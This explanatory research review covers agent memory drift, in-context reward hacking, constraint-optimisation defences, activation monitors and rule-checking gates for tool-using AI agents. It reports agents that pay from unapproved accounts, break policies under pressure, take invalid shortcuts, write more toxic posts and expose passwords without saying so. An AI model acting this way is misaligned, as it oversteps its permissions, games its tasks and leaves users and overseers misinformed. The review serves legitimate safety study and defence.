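Summaries can contain claims that appear in none of the original documents. In one case, an agent had processed two emails, one granting an employee severance pay of £15,000 and the other granting a colleague £25,000. Its memory condensed them into a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "semantic drift" for the gradual loss of accuracy through repeated summarising. It distinguishes this from procedural drift, in which an agent stores a clumsy workaround and keeps using it even after a simpler method would work.

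Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested newer models on two platforms where an agent has access to a user's files and command line. In one type of task, the agent had written itself a note on how to run a routine check, and following it carelessly would expose passwords. The researchers kept each of these notes unchanged and added up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless developer notes. Violations increased in all seven combinations of model and platform. Claude Opus 4.6 showed the smallest increase, while GPT-5.4 reached two failures in 20 tasks (10%) on one platform and six (30%) on the other. No agent pointed out that it had exposed a password.

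Stored preferences can affect actions more subtly. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models memories of a user's traits, such as impatience or thrift, then set tasks where those traits should not have mattered. The memories worsened the details of tool calls in 38% to 83% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories. For example, an agent that remembers a user's thrift might choose the shortest retention period for backups. The researchers refined their 105 scenarios to bring out the effect, but the comparison with neutral memories rules out the explanation that any extra text would do the same.

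Telling the agent to be sceptical of its memory helps somewhat. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat memories only as references and decide independently, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Unsafe choices in the 40 cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4% on average. Dabas and colleagues also found that neither prompts nor relevance filters fully solved the problem.

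### Testing and reversing updates

Operators can manage an agent's instructions and memory much as programmers manage code, by saving every version, testing each change on a fixed set of tasks before accepting it, and going back to an earlier version if the change turns out badly.

GEPA already does some of this when it compares a new prompt with its parent and then scores it on the validation set. The second test matters because a new prompt can often pass the first by luck. If a new prompt and its parent each have a 50% chance of solving any task, the new one will beat its parent on a batch of three tasks about a third of the time. Larger tests take more runs, and GEPA already uses most of its runs for validation. Excluding those, it needed only 79 to 737 runs per benchmark to find its best prompts.

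An updated prompt can also do well in validation and still perform worse than the original. A variant of GEPA that combines parts of different prompts selected the prompt with the best validation score on an instruction-following benchmark, but that prompt scored 28.2% on the final test, compared with 36.9% for the original. People can't always spot a bad change by reading it, either. Agrawal and colleagues also used GEPA to search for harmful additions to a prompt, and found that a few trivia facts, such as that honey never spoils, cut GPT-5 Mini's score on a maths competition from 76% to 10%. Most of its responses ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer.

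The test must also measure what the operator cares about. An agent that has learned that refunds earn high ratings would pass any test that scored it by its ratings. The fixed set should include requests the agent ought to refuse and jobs that could lead it to overstep, and the operator should block the update if the agent fails on those, even if average success improves. Al-Tawaha and colleagues have a useful method for testing memory. They test a read-only copy so that the test doesn't enter the agent's memory, and they run the same requests without memory to check whether the memory is at fault.

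A monitor can add protection between tests by examining what the agent has retrieved before it responds. Al-Tawaha and colleagues' monitor caught 97% of memory-related violations in the simulated medical practice and 98% in the university office. Based on their other figures, roughly half of its warnings in the medical practice and 60% in the university office were false alarms. That may be acceptable if a warning only makes the agent respond without its memory, but a person reviewing every warning would soon tire of it. *DriftGuard* (2026) instead estimates how much each retrieved memory contributes to a change in behaviour, and its tests focus on deliberate attacks.

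An update is easiest to reverse when lessons are stored as separate entries, as in ACE, because an operator can delete one and keep the rest. But a bad lesson may already have shaped later runs, and those runs may have produced further lessons. Restoring a complete version from before the bad lesson removes all of them, along with anything useful the agent has learned since. If the scaffold records which entries were in the context of each run, the operator can find the lessons that came from affected runs and delete only those. None of these methods reverses actions the agent has already taken, such as paying refunds.

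### Why updates weaken earlier test results

A test result describes an agent with a particular model, scaffold and context. Changing the stored lessons changes the context of every run that uses them, so earlier results describe a slightly different agent from the one now running. A small correction to one entry may make little difference. But Shao and colleagues' service agent behaved steadily in its first five tests, with no sign of what would happen by the sixth.

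The effect on rare failures is easier to see with numbers. For an agent that stays the same, 3,000 clean runs rule out a disaster rate above about one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. Suppose instead that the agent added a lesson after each of its 3,000 tasks, so that every task met a different version. If p_i is the chance of a disaster with version i, the chance of a clean record is

(1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_3000) ≤ e^(−(p_1 + p_2 + … + p_3000)).

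The right-hand side drops below 5% once the p_i add up to 3, an average of one in 1,000. The clean record therefore limits the average risk over the versions that have already run, but not p_3001, the risk with the lesson the agent has just stored.

Live learning also makes it harder to predict how one copy of an agent will behave from how another does. Two offices might start with identical agents, but after a month of serving different customers, one agent could grant a refund that the other would refuse.

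A reasonable compromise is to let the agent propose lessons during live use but apply them only in batches. With 100 test tasks and five runs of each, a weekly update requires 500 test runs. Updating after every task would require 500 each time for the same assurance. But an agent on a weekly schedule may repeat a mistake for days after recording how to avoid it, so an operator whose tools or prices change daily may have to accept less testing.

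## Why can an agent that improves on feedback cause side effects?

An agent that uses feedback to improve its work may harm things the feedback doesn't measure. The customer service agent that learned to grant refunds for high ratings did this over many runs, through its memory. This can also happen within a single run, because each result stays in the context and influences the next step. If an operator asks an agent to attract more replies to its posts, and angry posts get more replies, the agent may write angrier posts.

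The term for this, in-context reward hacking, comes from a 2024 paper by Pan, Jones and colleagues, *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*. Suppose R is the stand-in measure of success that the agent pursues, such as the number of replies, and S is the amount of harm. A run that goes from state w_0 to state w_n shows in-context reward hacking if

R(w_n) > R(w_0) and S(w_n) > S(w_0).

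Ordinary reward hacking occurs during training, when changes to a model's weights lead it to exploit a flaw in its scoring. When an agent improves on feedback while it runs, only its context changes.

The definition compares the beginning and end of a run and doesn't require that pursuing R caused the harm. Harm can rise for other reasons, as it did for the agent whose Enron emails became more sensitive. An agent that behaves equally badly from start to finish doesn't meet the definition.

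### Toxic posts and unauthorised payments

In Pan and colleagues' best-known experiment, GPT-4 wrote Twitter posts about 100 news topics in the style of four news organisations. In each round, it tried to write a more engaging post than the best one so far. GPT-3.5 judged which was more engaging, and the winner went into the next prompt. Over about ten rounds, both engagement and toxicity rose. The first version of a post about a deadly crowd crush in Seoul reported the tragic news, while a later version included "Demand CHANGE or it could be YOUR city next." Average toxicity stayed at about 0.1 or less on a scale from 0 to 1, so the posts became harsher but were mostly not extreme.

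The paper calls this output refinement, because the agent keeps improving one piece of work. In policy refinement, the agent changes its strategy after meeting an obstacle. For example, a simulated payment agent had to send someone $332, but the account didn't have enough money. The agent tried to add $1,000 and got an error. It then looked up the user's other accounts and paid from one of them without asking.

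The researchers studied policy refinement on 144 tasks from ToolEmu, a test in which a language model simulates the tools, and made some tool calls fail. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agents tended to commit more severe violations after each further error. The evidence that they also became more helpful is weaker, because the helpfulness score was a running total that included tasks with more and more errors, so it could not go down. The score still shows that the agents completed some tasks despite the errors.

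Telling GPT-4 that the posts must not be toxic reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. Among the three Claude 3 models tested, the effect was worse in larger models, perhaps because they are better at following the instruction to increase engagement. Pan (2026) includes these experiments in a doctoral thesis, *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, and writes that feedback loops later led to misbehaviour in commercial products, including Codex and xAI's chatbot Grok.

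### How LLM-based Constraint Optimization works

LLM-based Constraint Optimization (LCO), which Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *LCO*, tries to reduce in-context reward hacking without retraining the model. Its aim is to choose, in each state s, the action a that maximises

r(a, s) − e(a, s),

where r is the action's contribution to the stand-in goal and e is the harm it does as a side effect. The method has five steps:

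1. Before the task begins, the model writes three to five safety constraints specific to that task, and the scaffold adds them to the instructions.
2. At each step of the run, the model generates several candidate actions, five by default.
3. A toxicity scorer rates candidate posts, while GPT-4o rates candidate tool calls.
4. The model combines high-scoring candidates into new ones and alters low-scoring ones, an idea borrowed from genetic algorithms.
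5. GPT-4o picks the best candidate, old or new. If all the candidate tool calls are clearly unsafe, the run halts.

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete every file with "test" in its name. The agent has deleted two, but the third is protected, so the deletion fails. Deleting a file is worth 1 point, telling the user about a remaining file is worth 0.5, and removing a protection does 5 points of harm. Trying the same deletion again scores 0, because it will fail again. Removing the protection and then deleting the file scores 1 − 5 = −4. Leaving the file alone and telling the user scores 0.5, so the agent should do that. If the score didn't count harm, removing the protection and deleting the file would score 1, and the agent would choose that instead.

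LCO doesn't calculate such points for tool calls. GPT-4o judges usefulness and harm together, so the method works only if GPT-4o recognises the harm. A written constraint such as "do not delete or change protected files" makes it more likely to do so. The constraint may be needed because step 4 can itself produce the unsafe action. To alter a candidate, step 4 prompts the model to use a different tool, for example by switching from deleting to editing, and an agent might remove a file's protection by editing its settings.

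Wan and colleagues give a less clear example. An agent without LCO had to delete all items containing "Test" from a to-do list. When the app blocked the deletion of a protected item, the agent tried to change the item's status. This counted as unsafe, even though the app blocked the change and the item already had that status. The agent then deleted an unprotected item. According to the paper, the agent with LCO skipped the protected item and deleted the others. In the printed record, however, it found two different items, could delete neither because other workflows depended on them, and stopped. The simulator had given the two agents different lists, so the example doesn't show how an agent with LCO would have handled the first list.

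### Results on four models

The table compares LCO with no defence and with two simpler methods. With Self-Defense, the model checks whether each of its outputs is safe and tries again if not. Goal Priority is an instruction to put safety above helpfulness.

| Model | Measure | No defence | Self-Defense | Goal Priority | LCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Runs with rising toxicity | 54.5% | 58.8% | 42.1% | 46.2% |
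| GPT-3.5 | Unsafe tool use | 31.7% | 9.9% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Helpfulness (out of 10) | 6.24 | 4.57 | 8.41 | 6.24 |
| GPT-4 | Runs with rising toxicity | 76.0% | 74.5% | 70.0% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4 | Unsafe tool use | 22.2% | 7.0% | 16.2% | 7.0% |
| GPT-4 | Helpfulness (out of 10) | 7.57 | 4.17 | 7.58 | 7.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Runs with rising toxicity | 68.8% | 60.0% | 35.0% | 42.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Unsafe tool use | 21.5% | 16.7% | 17.4% | 4.2% |
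| Qwen2.5-72B | Helpfulness (out of 10) | 6.69 | 4.35 | 7.47 | 7.06 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | Runs with rising toxicity | 85.0% | 57.9% | 70.0% | 52.6% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | Unsafe tool use | 33.1% | 9.8% | 14.6% | 6.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | Helpfulness (out of 10) | 6.22 | 4.37 | 7.70 | 6.36 |

The researchers compared every pair of posts in a run to decide whether toxicity rose. If the later post is more toxic in C pairs and less toxic in D pairs among n posts, Kendall's coefficient is (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2), and a positive value means rising toxicity. For scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.08, toxicity rises in five of the six pairs and falls in one, which gives 4/6, or about 0.67. If toxicity only fluctuated at random, about half of all runs would have a positive value. LCO's 46.2% and 52.6% are therefore close to what we would expect with no trend, and its 36.7% with GPT-4 means that toxicity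 fell more often than it rose. The measure counts a tiny rise as much as a large one.

LCO clearly reduced unsafe tool use on all four models. But Goal Priority, which only adds text to the prompt, did better than LCO on toxicity for two models and matched it on unsafe tool use for GPT-3.5. Goal Priority also scored higher on helpfulness for every model. LCO's advantage is in tool use with the other three models, where 15% to 17% of runs were still unsafe under Goal Priority.

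### Doubts about the results

Wan and colleagues report different rates of unsafe tool use for LCO in two experiments. The main comparison gives 6.99% for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The second experiment, which tests the parts of the method separately, gives 2.08% and 0.69%, respectively. The toxicity and helpfulness scores are identical in both, so these seem to be the same runs, but the paper doesn't explain why the rates differ. The abstract's reduction of 15.23 percentage points is based on the higher rate for GPT-4.

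The discrepancy affects whether the full method is worth using. With GPT-4, 2.08% of runs were unsafe when constraints were used without the sampling steps, and 2.78% were unsafe when sampling was used without constraints. If the rate for full LCO is 0.69%, combining the two is best, though only by two or three runs in 144. If it is 6.99%, either part alone works better than the combination.

The toxicity results don't have this problem, and they suggest that most of the improvement comes from the constraints. With GPT-4, toxicity rose in 41.7% of runs with constraints alone, 60.5% with sampling alone and 36.7% with both.

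The helpfulness scores don't show how many tasks the agents completed. GPT-4 assigned these scores using instructions that reward a justified refusal and severely penalise unsafe actions, so an agent that deletes nothing can get a high score if it explains why. The safety scores are also somewhat circular, because GPT-4o chooses LCO's actions and the closely related GPT-4 judges whether they were safe, so both may miss the same harms. GPT-4o chose the same action as human annotators in 92.5% of test cases, but the two models could still make the same mistakes.

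It is also unclear how much of the unsafe behaviour came from feedback. When the researchers raised the maximum number of tool errors per run from zero to three, unprotected GPT-3.5 was unsafe in 10%, 14%, 32% and 8% of runs. GPT-4's rate was 10% with no errors and 6% with up to three. These percentages seem to come from about 50 runs each, so they are noisy, but they don't support the earlier finding that GPT-4 behaves worse with each error. Some of the unsafe behaviour that LCO prevents may occur even without feedback.

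The extra sampling takes many more model calls and tokens. In one test, agents without LCO made 4.6 model calls per task and were unsafe in 18.8% of runs. Generating three candidates per step reduced the unsafe rate to 4.4%, but took 24.4 calls per task and nearly five times as many tokens. Generating one candidate achieved roughly 70% of that reduction, bringing the rate to 8.6% with about twice the original tokens. An operator could reasonably start by having the model write task-specific constraints, and generate several candidates only where a mistake would be serious.

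### Tests on newer models

All four models in the LCO experiments date from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't show whether LCO would help current agents. Recent studies show that the underlying problem persists.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested repeated feedback directly in *COBALT*. They gave models programming problems and swapped the expected answers of two example tests, making both wrong. If the correct answers for inputs 2 and 3 were 4 and 9, the altered tests would list 9 and 4. After each attempt, the model saw one test that its program had failed. On 184 problems, all six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, became less likely to produce a program that passed a hidden set of correct tests. Claude kept getting worse over successive rounds, although it kept improving with correct feedback. GPT-5 tended to change its program to fit a wrong test, then change it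 back when it saw a correct one.

The models seldom wrote the wrong answers directly into their programs. More often, they rejected their original reading of the problem and solved a different one. They may have relied too heavily on the tests more than tried to exploit them, and the only damage was a broken program. But the risk to an operator is similar, because the agent appears to be fixing failures while its work gets worse. Keeping earlier versions and checking them against tests the agent can't see would limit the damage.

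Other studies vary the pressure to succeed instead of the number of feedback rounds. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, gave 12 open-weight models office tasks that they could finish only by breaking a rule, such as paying a claim on hold for a fraud review. When the rule was in an internal document, the models broke it in 32.2% of runs. The rate rose to 43.6% when the scaffold added an instruction to see the task through and sent the models back to work each time they stopped early. The agents had nearly always seen the rule before breaking it. In the runs that a model examined in detail, agents most often broke the rule by using an emergency option after the normal route had failed, much as the payment agent turned to another account.

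Repeated prompting can explain at most half of that increase, because the other half of the added violations came before the scaffold sent any agent back to work. An instruction to finish the job can therefore cause violations on its own. Under pressure, GLM 5.3 broke document rules in 1.0% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%, so the choice of model can matter far more than the wording of the request.

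*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, 2025) found similar variation among 12 models working towards performance targets, with violation rates from 0.0% to 62.8%. Some models later judged their own actions unethical. More pressure doesn't necessarily bring better results. In *EAIR* (2026), groups of customer service agents exceeded a $40 limit on compensation, mostly by making several payments that were each permitted. Violations occurred in 21 of 30 runs, and in 26 of 30 under stronger performance pressure, a difference small enough to be chance. The share of service targets met stayed at 7.3%.

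Instructions still only partly prevent agents from taking shortcuts. *BAITBENCH* (2026) offers agents shortcuts in machine learning tasks and compares an ordinary prompt with one that asks for valid solutions. In 552 matched pairs of runs, asking for valid solutions reduced the share of runs in which agents took a shortcut from 61% to 56%. Agents that took the shortcut under both prompts were more likely to acknowledge that the solution was invalid when asked for a valid one, but they submitted it anyway.

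*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reported better results with a more specific instruction, which told agents to ask before changing anything outside the system or anything the user hadn't named. Harmful side effects fell from 18.3% to 5.2% of tasks with GPT-5.4, but task success fell from 95.7% to 79.1%. Two other models showed a similar trade-off.

### Detecting reward hacking from activations

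An operator with access to a model's activations might detect reward hacking before the agent acts. In the ICML workshop paper *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) tested this on small add-ons to open-weight models. They trained some add-ons on ordinary examples, some on examples of reward hacking and some on mixtures. A classifier then learned to distinguish the first two kinds by their activations and scored each from 0 to 1.

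The agents worked on simulated household tasks with added shortcuts, such as choosing an easy grader or falsely claiming to have finished. A high score didn't reliably mean that an agent would take one. The Qwen version trained only on reward hacking had the highest average score, 0.97, but took shortcuts in less than 2% of its steps. A version trained on a mixture scored 0.89 and took them in 45% of steps. (That figure may be twice the true one, since the paper's total of 184 shortcut steps fits a rate of about 22%.)

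The classifier was still somewhat useful for predicting the next action. Flagging the 20% of steps with the highest predicted risk caught 68% of the shortcuts, compared with 20% for random flagging. But shortcuts were rare, so more than nine in ten flags would have been false alarms. Adding a measure of the model's uncertainty about its next token improved the overall ranking of risky steps but caught slightly fewer shortcuts at the 20% cut-off. Steering the activations away from the reward-hacking direction reduced shortcuts in some of the mixed versions.

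The experiment doesn't show that ordinary models hack rewards in this way. The Qwen version trained on ordinary examples took shortcuts in only 0.3% of its steps, and the Llama versions took essentially none even after training on reward hacking. The researchers also trained the classifier on models they had deliberately trained to misbehave, and an agent that drifts into harmful behaviour during a run may have different activations. Because it raises so many false alarms, a monitor like this would be better for choosing which runs to examine than for stopping an agent automatically.

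## Can fixed rules checked before each action prevent unintended ones?

A gate is ordinary code between the model and its tools. When the model makes a tool call, the scaffold pauses the call and gives the gate the tool's name, the arguments and any data the rule needs, such as the booking that the call would cancel. The gate allows or rejects the call. If the gate rejects it, the tool doesn't run, and the model receives the reason instead of a result. In some systems, the gate can also require a person to confirm the call before it runs.

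A gate always returns the same result for the same call and data, whereas an action classifier may not. It also takes little compute because it needs no model calls. It blocks any call its rules forbid, even if the model generates that call in every run, but it does nothing about calls that no rule covers.

### Writing a rule

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, introduced a small language for such rules. Each rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response. This one covers bank transfers:

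```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". If a user asks the agent to send $100 to Bob and the agent picks the user's son, the transfer goes ahead. If it picks a new colleague also called Bob, it must ask the user first. The hard part is writing `is_to_family_member`, which needs an accurate list of the family's accounts. Instead of asking the user, a rule can end the run, carry out a preset action or make the model reconsider.

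Wang and colleagues tested their rules on three kinds of agent. A coding agent received 750 risky requests and tried to run code in response to 422 of them. The rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 91% if two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the requested flaw are excluded. Reviewers judged about one in six of the flagged programs harmless and let them run. For a simulated household robot, the rules prevented every hazardous task, while success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. With the rules, self-driving software obeyed the law in all eight scenarios in which it had previously broken a traffic rule or got stuck. Checking a rule's conditions took one to three milliseconds, in runs that lasted 10 to 25 seconds.

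The researchers wrote these rules from descriptions of the same risks they then tested. The results therefore show that the language can express useful rules, but not how many risks an operator would anticipate. Having a model write the rules only partly solves this. OpenAI's o1, given a tenth of the cases as examples, wrote rules that stopped 87% of the risky code in the rest. Some of its rules were too narrow and protected only the system files named in the examples. Others were too broad. When asked to prevent unsafe pouring, o1 banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a plant.

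### Four gates for airline bookings

Gates can also help an agent complete its task by blocking actions that would have ruined the result. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested this in *Reason Less, Verify More* on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In each task, the agent must either refuse a request that violates the company's policy or make the right change (*PolicyGuide*, 2026).

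The airline's tools accept any well-formed request. The cancellation tool checks that a booking exists and then cancels it, even if the policy makes that booking non-refundable. In 78% of its failures, GPT-4o mini left the database in a wrong state and no tool reported an error, so neither the agent nor the operator had a signal that anything needed fixing.

The researchers wrote four gates, each a short function that can read the database but not change it. They counted a rejection as correct if the benchmark's reference solution didn't include the rejected call.

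| Gate | What it blocks | Rejections checked | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Cancelling a booking that isn't eligible because of its fare, timing, insurance or flights already taken | 161 | 100% |
| Read before write | Changing a record that the agent hasn't read in this session | 90 | 78% |
| Baggage | Charging wrongly for free bags, or removing bags against the policy | 42 | 5% |
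| Passenger count | Changing the number of passengers | 9 | 100% |

With the gates, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs in each condition. A replication with new random seeds and 750 runs per condition gave nearly the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent. Its pass^5, the chance of succeeding in all five runs of a task, rose from 8.0% to 26.0%.

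If the gates caused the improvement, it should appear mainly in the tasks where they rejected something. They did so in 26 of the 50 tasks, and success there rose by 19.2 percentage points, from 13.8% to 33.1%. In the other 24 tasks it rose by 5.0 points, from 46.7% to 51.7%. Weighting each gain by its share of the tasks gives the overall figure:

(26/50) × 19.2 + (24/50) × 5.0 ≈ 10.0 + 2.4 = 12.4.

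A gate that never rejects a call can't affect the result, so the 2.4 points are probably chance. The 95% confidence interval for the second group runs from a loss of 5.0 points to a gain of 14.2. The gates' real contribution may therefore be closer to 10 points than 12.

Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation gate with nearly all of the 12-point gain. They had also tested a set of five gates by removing one at a time. Removing the cancellation gate lowered the success rate by 2 points, while removing any of the others raised it by 3 to 6. This supports their view, but the 2-point loss is surprisingly small compared with the gain they credit to the gate. Even the passenger-count gate, which was never wrong, appeared to do harm. These individual effects are probably too noisy to rely on.

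In 40 of its 42 rejections, the baggage gate blocked a change that the reference solution makes. A deterministic check can be wrong in the same way every time, and an operator won't know without auditing what it rejects.

A gate can block a forbidden action even if the model believes a user's lie, because the gate takes the facts from the database. Better instructions probably can't do this. In one task, the user lies about the circumstances of a booking to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with gates handled this correctly in all 16 attempts, and agents without them in at most one of 16.

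The evidence for newer models is weaker. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers didn't replicate this, and the confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. In 43 of the 250 runs, GPT-5.2 still attempted at least one change that the gates rejected. In three tasks where the gates intervened, the agent did worse than before.

Gates added little in two further tests. In τ²-bench's retail tasks, the tools already reject many forbidden requests. Success went from 62.5% without gates to 57.8% with them over 64 runs. The difference could be due to chance, but a bug in the gates also blocked some corrected calls. On BFCL, which tests whether models call functions correctly, a gate rejected nothing in 200 tasks and the score barely changed. Gates help when a tool accepts forbidden requests and the agent makes them. An operator who controls the tool can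 instead put the rule inside it, which protects against every program that uses the tool. Railway did this when it extended its 48-hour deletion delay to its API.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from blocking. When a gate blocks an action, the agent also learns which rule it broke, and that information may help by itself. The researchers didn't test whether stating the same rules forcefully in the prompt would work as well. They also tested the gates on the same tasks they had written them for.

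### A larger test with formal proofs

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, found no gain in task success from 45 rules written for τ²-bench's retail, airline and telecom tasks. The team used Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs, to prove that its checking software applies the rules exactly as defined. When a check itself fails, for example because a record is missing, Reddy's gates let the call through, while LeanGuard blocks it. Letting the call through avoids interrupting legitimate work because of a bug, but blocking is safer for an action such as deleting a database.

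Across five Qwen models, agents without LeanGuard executed at least 33 forbidden calls that changed the database, while agents with it executed none. Task success was 72.7% without LeanGuard and 70.9% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. When LeanGuard rejected calls without giving a reason, success fell to 68.9%, a statistically significant drop.

How often the rules blocked or would have blocked a call may help explain why the two studies' results differ. The 33 forbidden calls occurred in 28 of 1,390 runs, or 2%, so preventing them could have raised success by only about two points. Reddy's gates rejected a call in a third of GPT-4o mini's runs. An operator can estimate the benefit beforehand by running the rules over old logs and counting the calls they would have rejected.

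### Rules about the order of actions

Some actions are harmful only because of what has or hasn't happened before them. For example, looking up a customer's order is routine after the customer has proved their identity, but doing it earlier leaks information. According to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the defences that developers ship are mostly rules about a single call or prompt.

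Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, a system with a language for rules about order. A *Before* rule requires that whenever the agent calls tool A, it has already called tool B. An *After* rule requires that whenever the agent calls A, it calls B at some later point. A *Seq* rule requires that both calls happen, in order. For the customer's order, the rule in logical notation is roughly

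∀t: lookup at t ⇒ ∃t′ < t: identity check at t′, with result = owner of the order.

In words, whenever the agent looks up an order at step t, an identity check at an earlier step t′ must have returned the order's owner. If the rule required only that some identity check had succeeded, a customer could identify themselves truthfully and then read somebody else's order.

Agent-C records every tool call and its result. When the model proposes a new call, Agent-C adds it to the record and checks the record against the rules using a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. If no continuation of the run could satisfy the rules, Agent-C rejects the call and the model generates another. Agent-C can discard just the part of the call that caused the problem if the model is open-weight, much as constrained decoding rules out badly formatted text,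 but it has to request a whole new call from a rented model.

The table shows results on ordinary customer service tasks from τ-bench. "Completed" means that the agent finished the task and broke no rule.

| Model | Tasks | Conformance without Agent-C | Conformance with | Completed without | Completed with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
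| GPT-5 | Retail | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Retail | 37.7% | 100% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Airline | 35.3% | 100% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

Conformance is perfect by design, since a call that breaks a rule can't execute. This result shows that the software works, but not that the rules cover all of a company's policy. Some of the improvement in completed tasks also comes from the scoring, which counts a run as a failure if it broke a rule to reach the right result.

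The benefit is clearest when a customer tries to cheat. Kamath and colleagues wrote 17 such retail tasks, including one in which the customer demands a refund to a PayPal account after paying by card. Even though the policy was in its instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29% of these tasks without Agent-C and in none with it.

With the same policies written as AgentSpec rules, Qwen3-32B reached 84% conformance on retail tasks and 79% on airline tasks. It completed fewer retail tasks than with Agent-C (37.4%) but slightly more airline tasks (38.7%). Agent-C's developers ran this comparison, and they may have had more practice with their own language. Checking the rules also slowed Qwen3-32B, which took an average of 480 seconds per task with Agent-C, 409 with AgentSpec and 333 with neither.

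### Estimating the chance of an unsafe state

A rule that forbids a state may take effect too late to prevent it. Suppose a household robot must not stay out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. At the tenth minute, the robot may be too far away to get back in time. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that intervenes earlier, when the chance of reaching an unsafe state becomes too high.

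An expert first chooses the facts that matter, such as whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether the time limit has passed. Each combination of true and false is one state. The system then counts how often the robot moved from each state to each other state in recorded runs. In the paper's example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on 31 times, so the probability of that transition is 31/184, or about 17%. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. (The system adds one to the count of every possible transition, so that a move nobody has yet observed doesn't get a probability of zero.)

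The chain gives the probability of ever reaching the unsafe state. Suppose that when the robot is in the kitchen with the stove on, it turns the stove off 90% of the time and walks out 10% of the time. Once outside, it comes back 80% of the time and stays away too long 20% of the time. If x is the chance of an eventual violation from inside the kitchen and y the chance from outside, then

x = 0.1y and y = 0.2 + 0.8x.

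The solution is x ≈ 0.02 and y ≈ 0.22. The robot's chance of staying safe is therefore 98% in the kitchen and 78% outside it. A monitor with a threshold of 90% would intervene as soon as the robot left the kitchen, although the robot had not yet broken the rule.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested this on simulated household tasks with a GPT-4o mini agent. The monitor either stopped the run or added a warning to the agent's context.

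| Intervention | Unsafe | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop if the chance of staying safe is below 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop below 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop below 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting made the agent very safe but nearly useless. Warning the agent was a much better compromise, since it prevented about two thirds of the unsafe outcomes and kept 80% of the completed tasks. However, a warning is only an instruction, which the agent can ignore.

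The same method gave early warnings of traffic violations and collisions in a driving simulator. The longest warning, 38.7 seconds, came with a threshold of 70%, but at that setting the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe drive. At 30% it raised no false alarms and its longest warning was 15.8 seconds, though in three of the seven scenarios the warning came less than a second before the violation.

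The probabilities are also rough estimates, based on 30 recorded runs per task. The researchers calculated that getting within 10 percentage points of the true value, with 95% confidence, would take between 530 and 100,000 runs for the household tasks. Even those figures hold only if the chosen facts capture everything relevant to what happens next. A chain built from earlier runs may also be wrong for an agent that has since learned new lessons.

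### What a gate can enforce in principle

Some policies are beyond any gate, however well somebody writes it. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out which ones, using an assistant that sends emails and makes payments. One of its policies caps the total that it can send to each recipient per day. To enforce this, a gate keeps a running total for each recipient and allows a payment v only if

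amount already sent today + v ≤ cap.

If the cap is $500 and the agent has already sent $450, the gate allows another $50 but rejects $51. The gate can just as easily enforce a ban on sending anything after the user revokes access. Any violation of either rule happens at a definite step, and nothing the agent does later can undo it. Computer scientists call such rules safety properties, using "safety" in a narrower sense than the everyday one.

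A gate enforces a policy perfectly if it lets no violation through and never blocks an action in a compliant run. Ray proves that this is possible if and only if the policy is of this kind and the gate has enough memory to recognise the violating step. In the simple half of the proof, the gate follows the run and rejects the next action exactly when it would cause a violation. A compliant run contains no such action, so the gate never interferes with it.

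A gate can stop a forbidden step, but blocking alone can't make a required later step happen. Consider the policy "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation." An agent that proposes a payment hasn't violated it yet. If the gate allows the payment, the agent may never send the confirmation, and the gate can't take the money back. If the gate blocks the payment, it also stops agents that would have confirmed.

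Agent-C's *After* rules have this limit. Such a rule may require an agent that has opened a file to close it later, and Agent-C lets the agent continue as long as it can still close the file. If the agent tries to finish without doing so, Agent-C can only mark the run as having ended in error, and the guarantee covers only runs that end normally.

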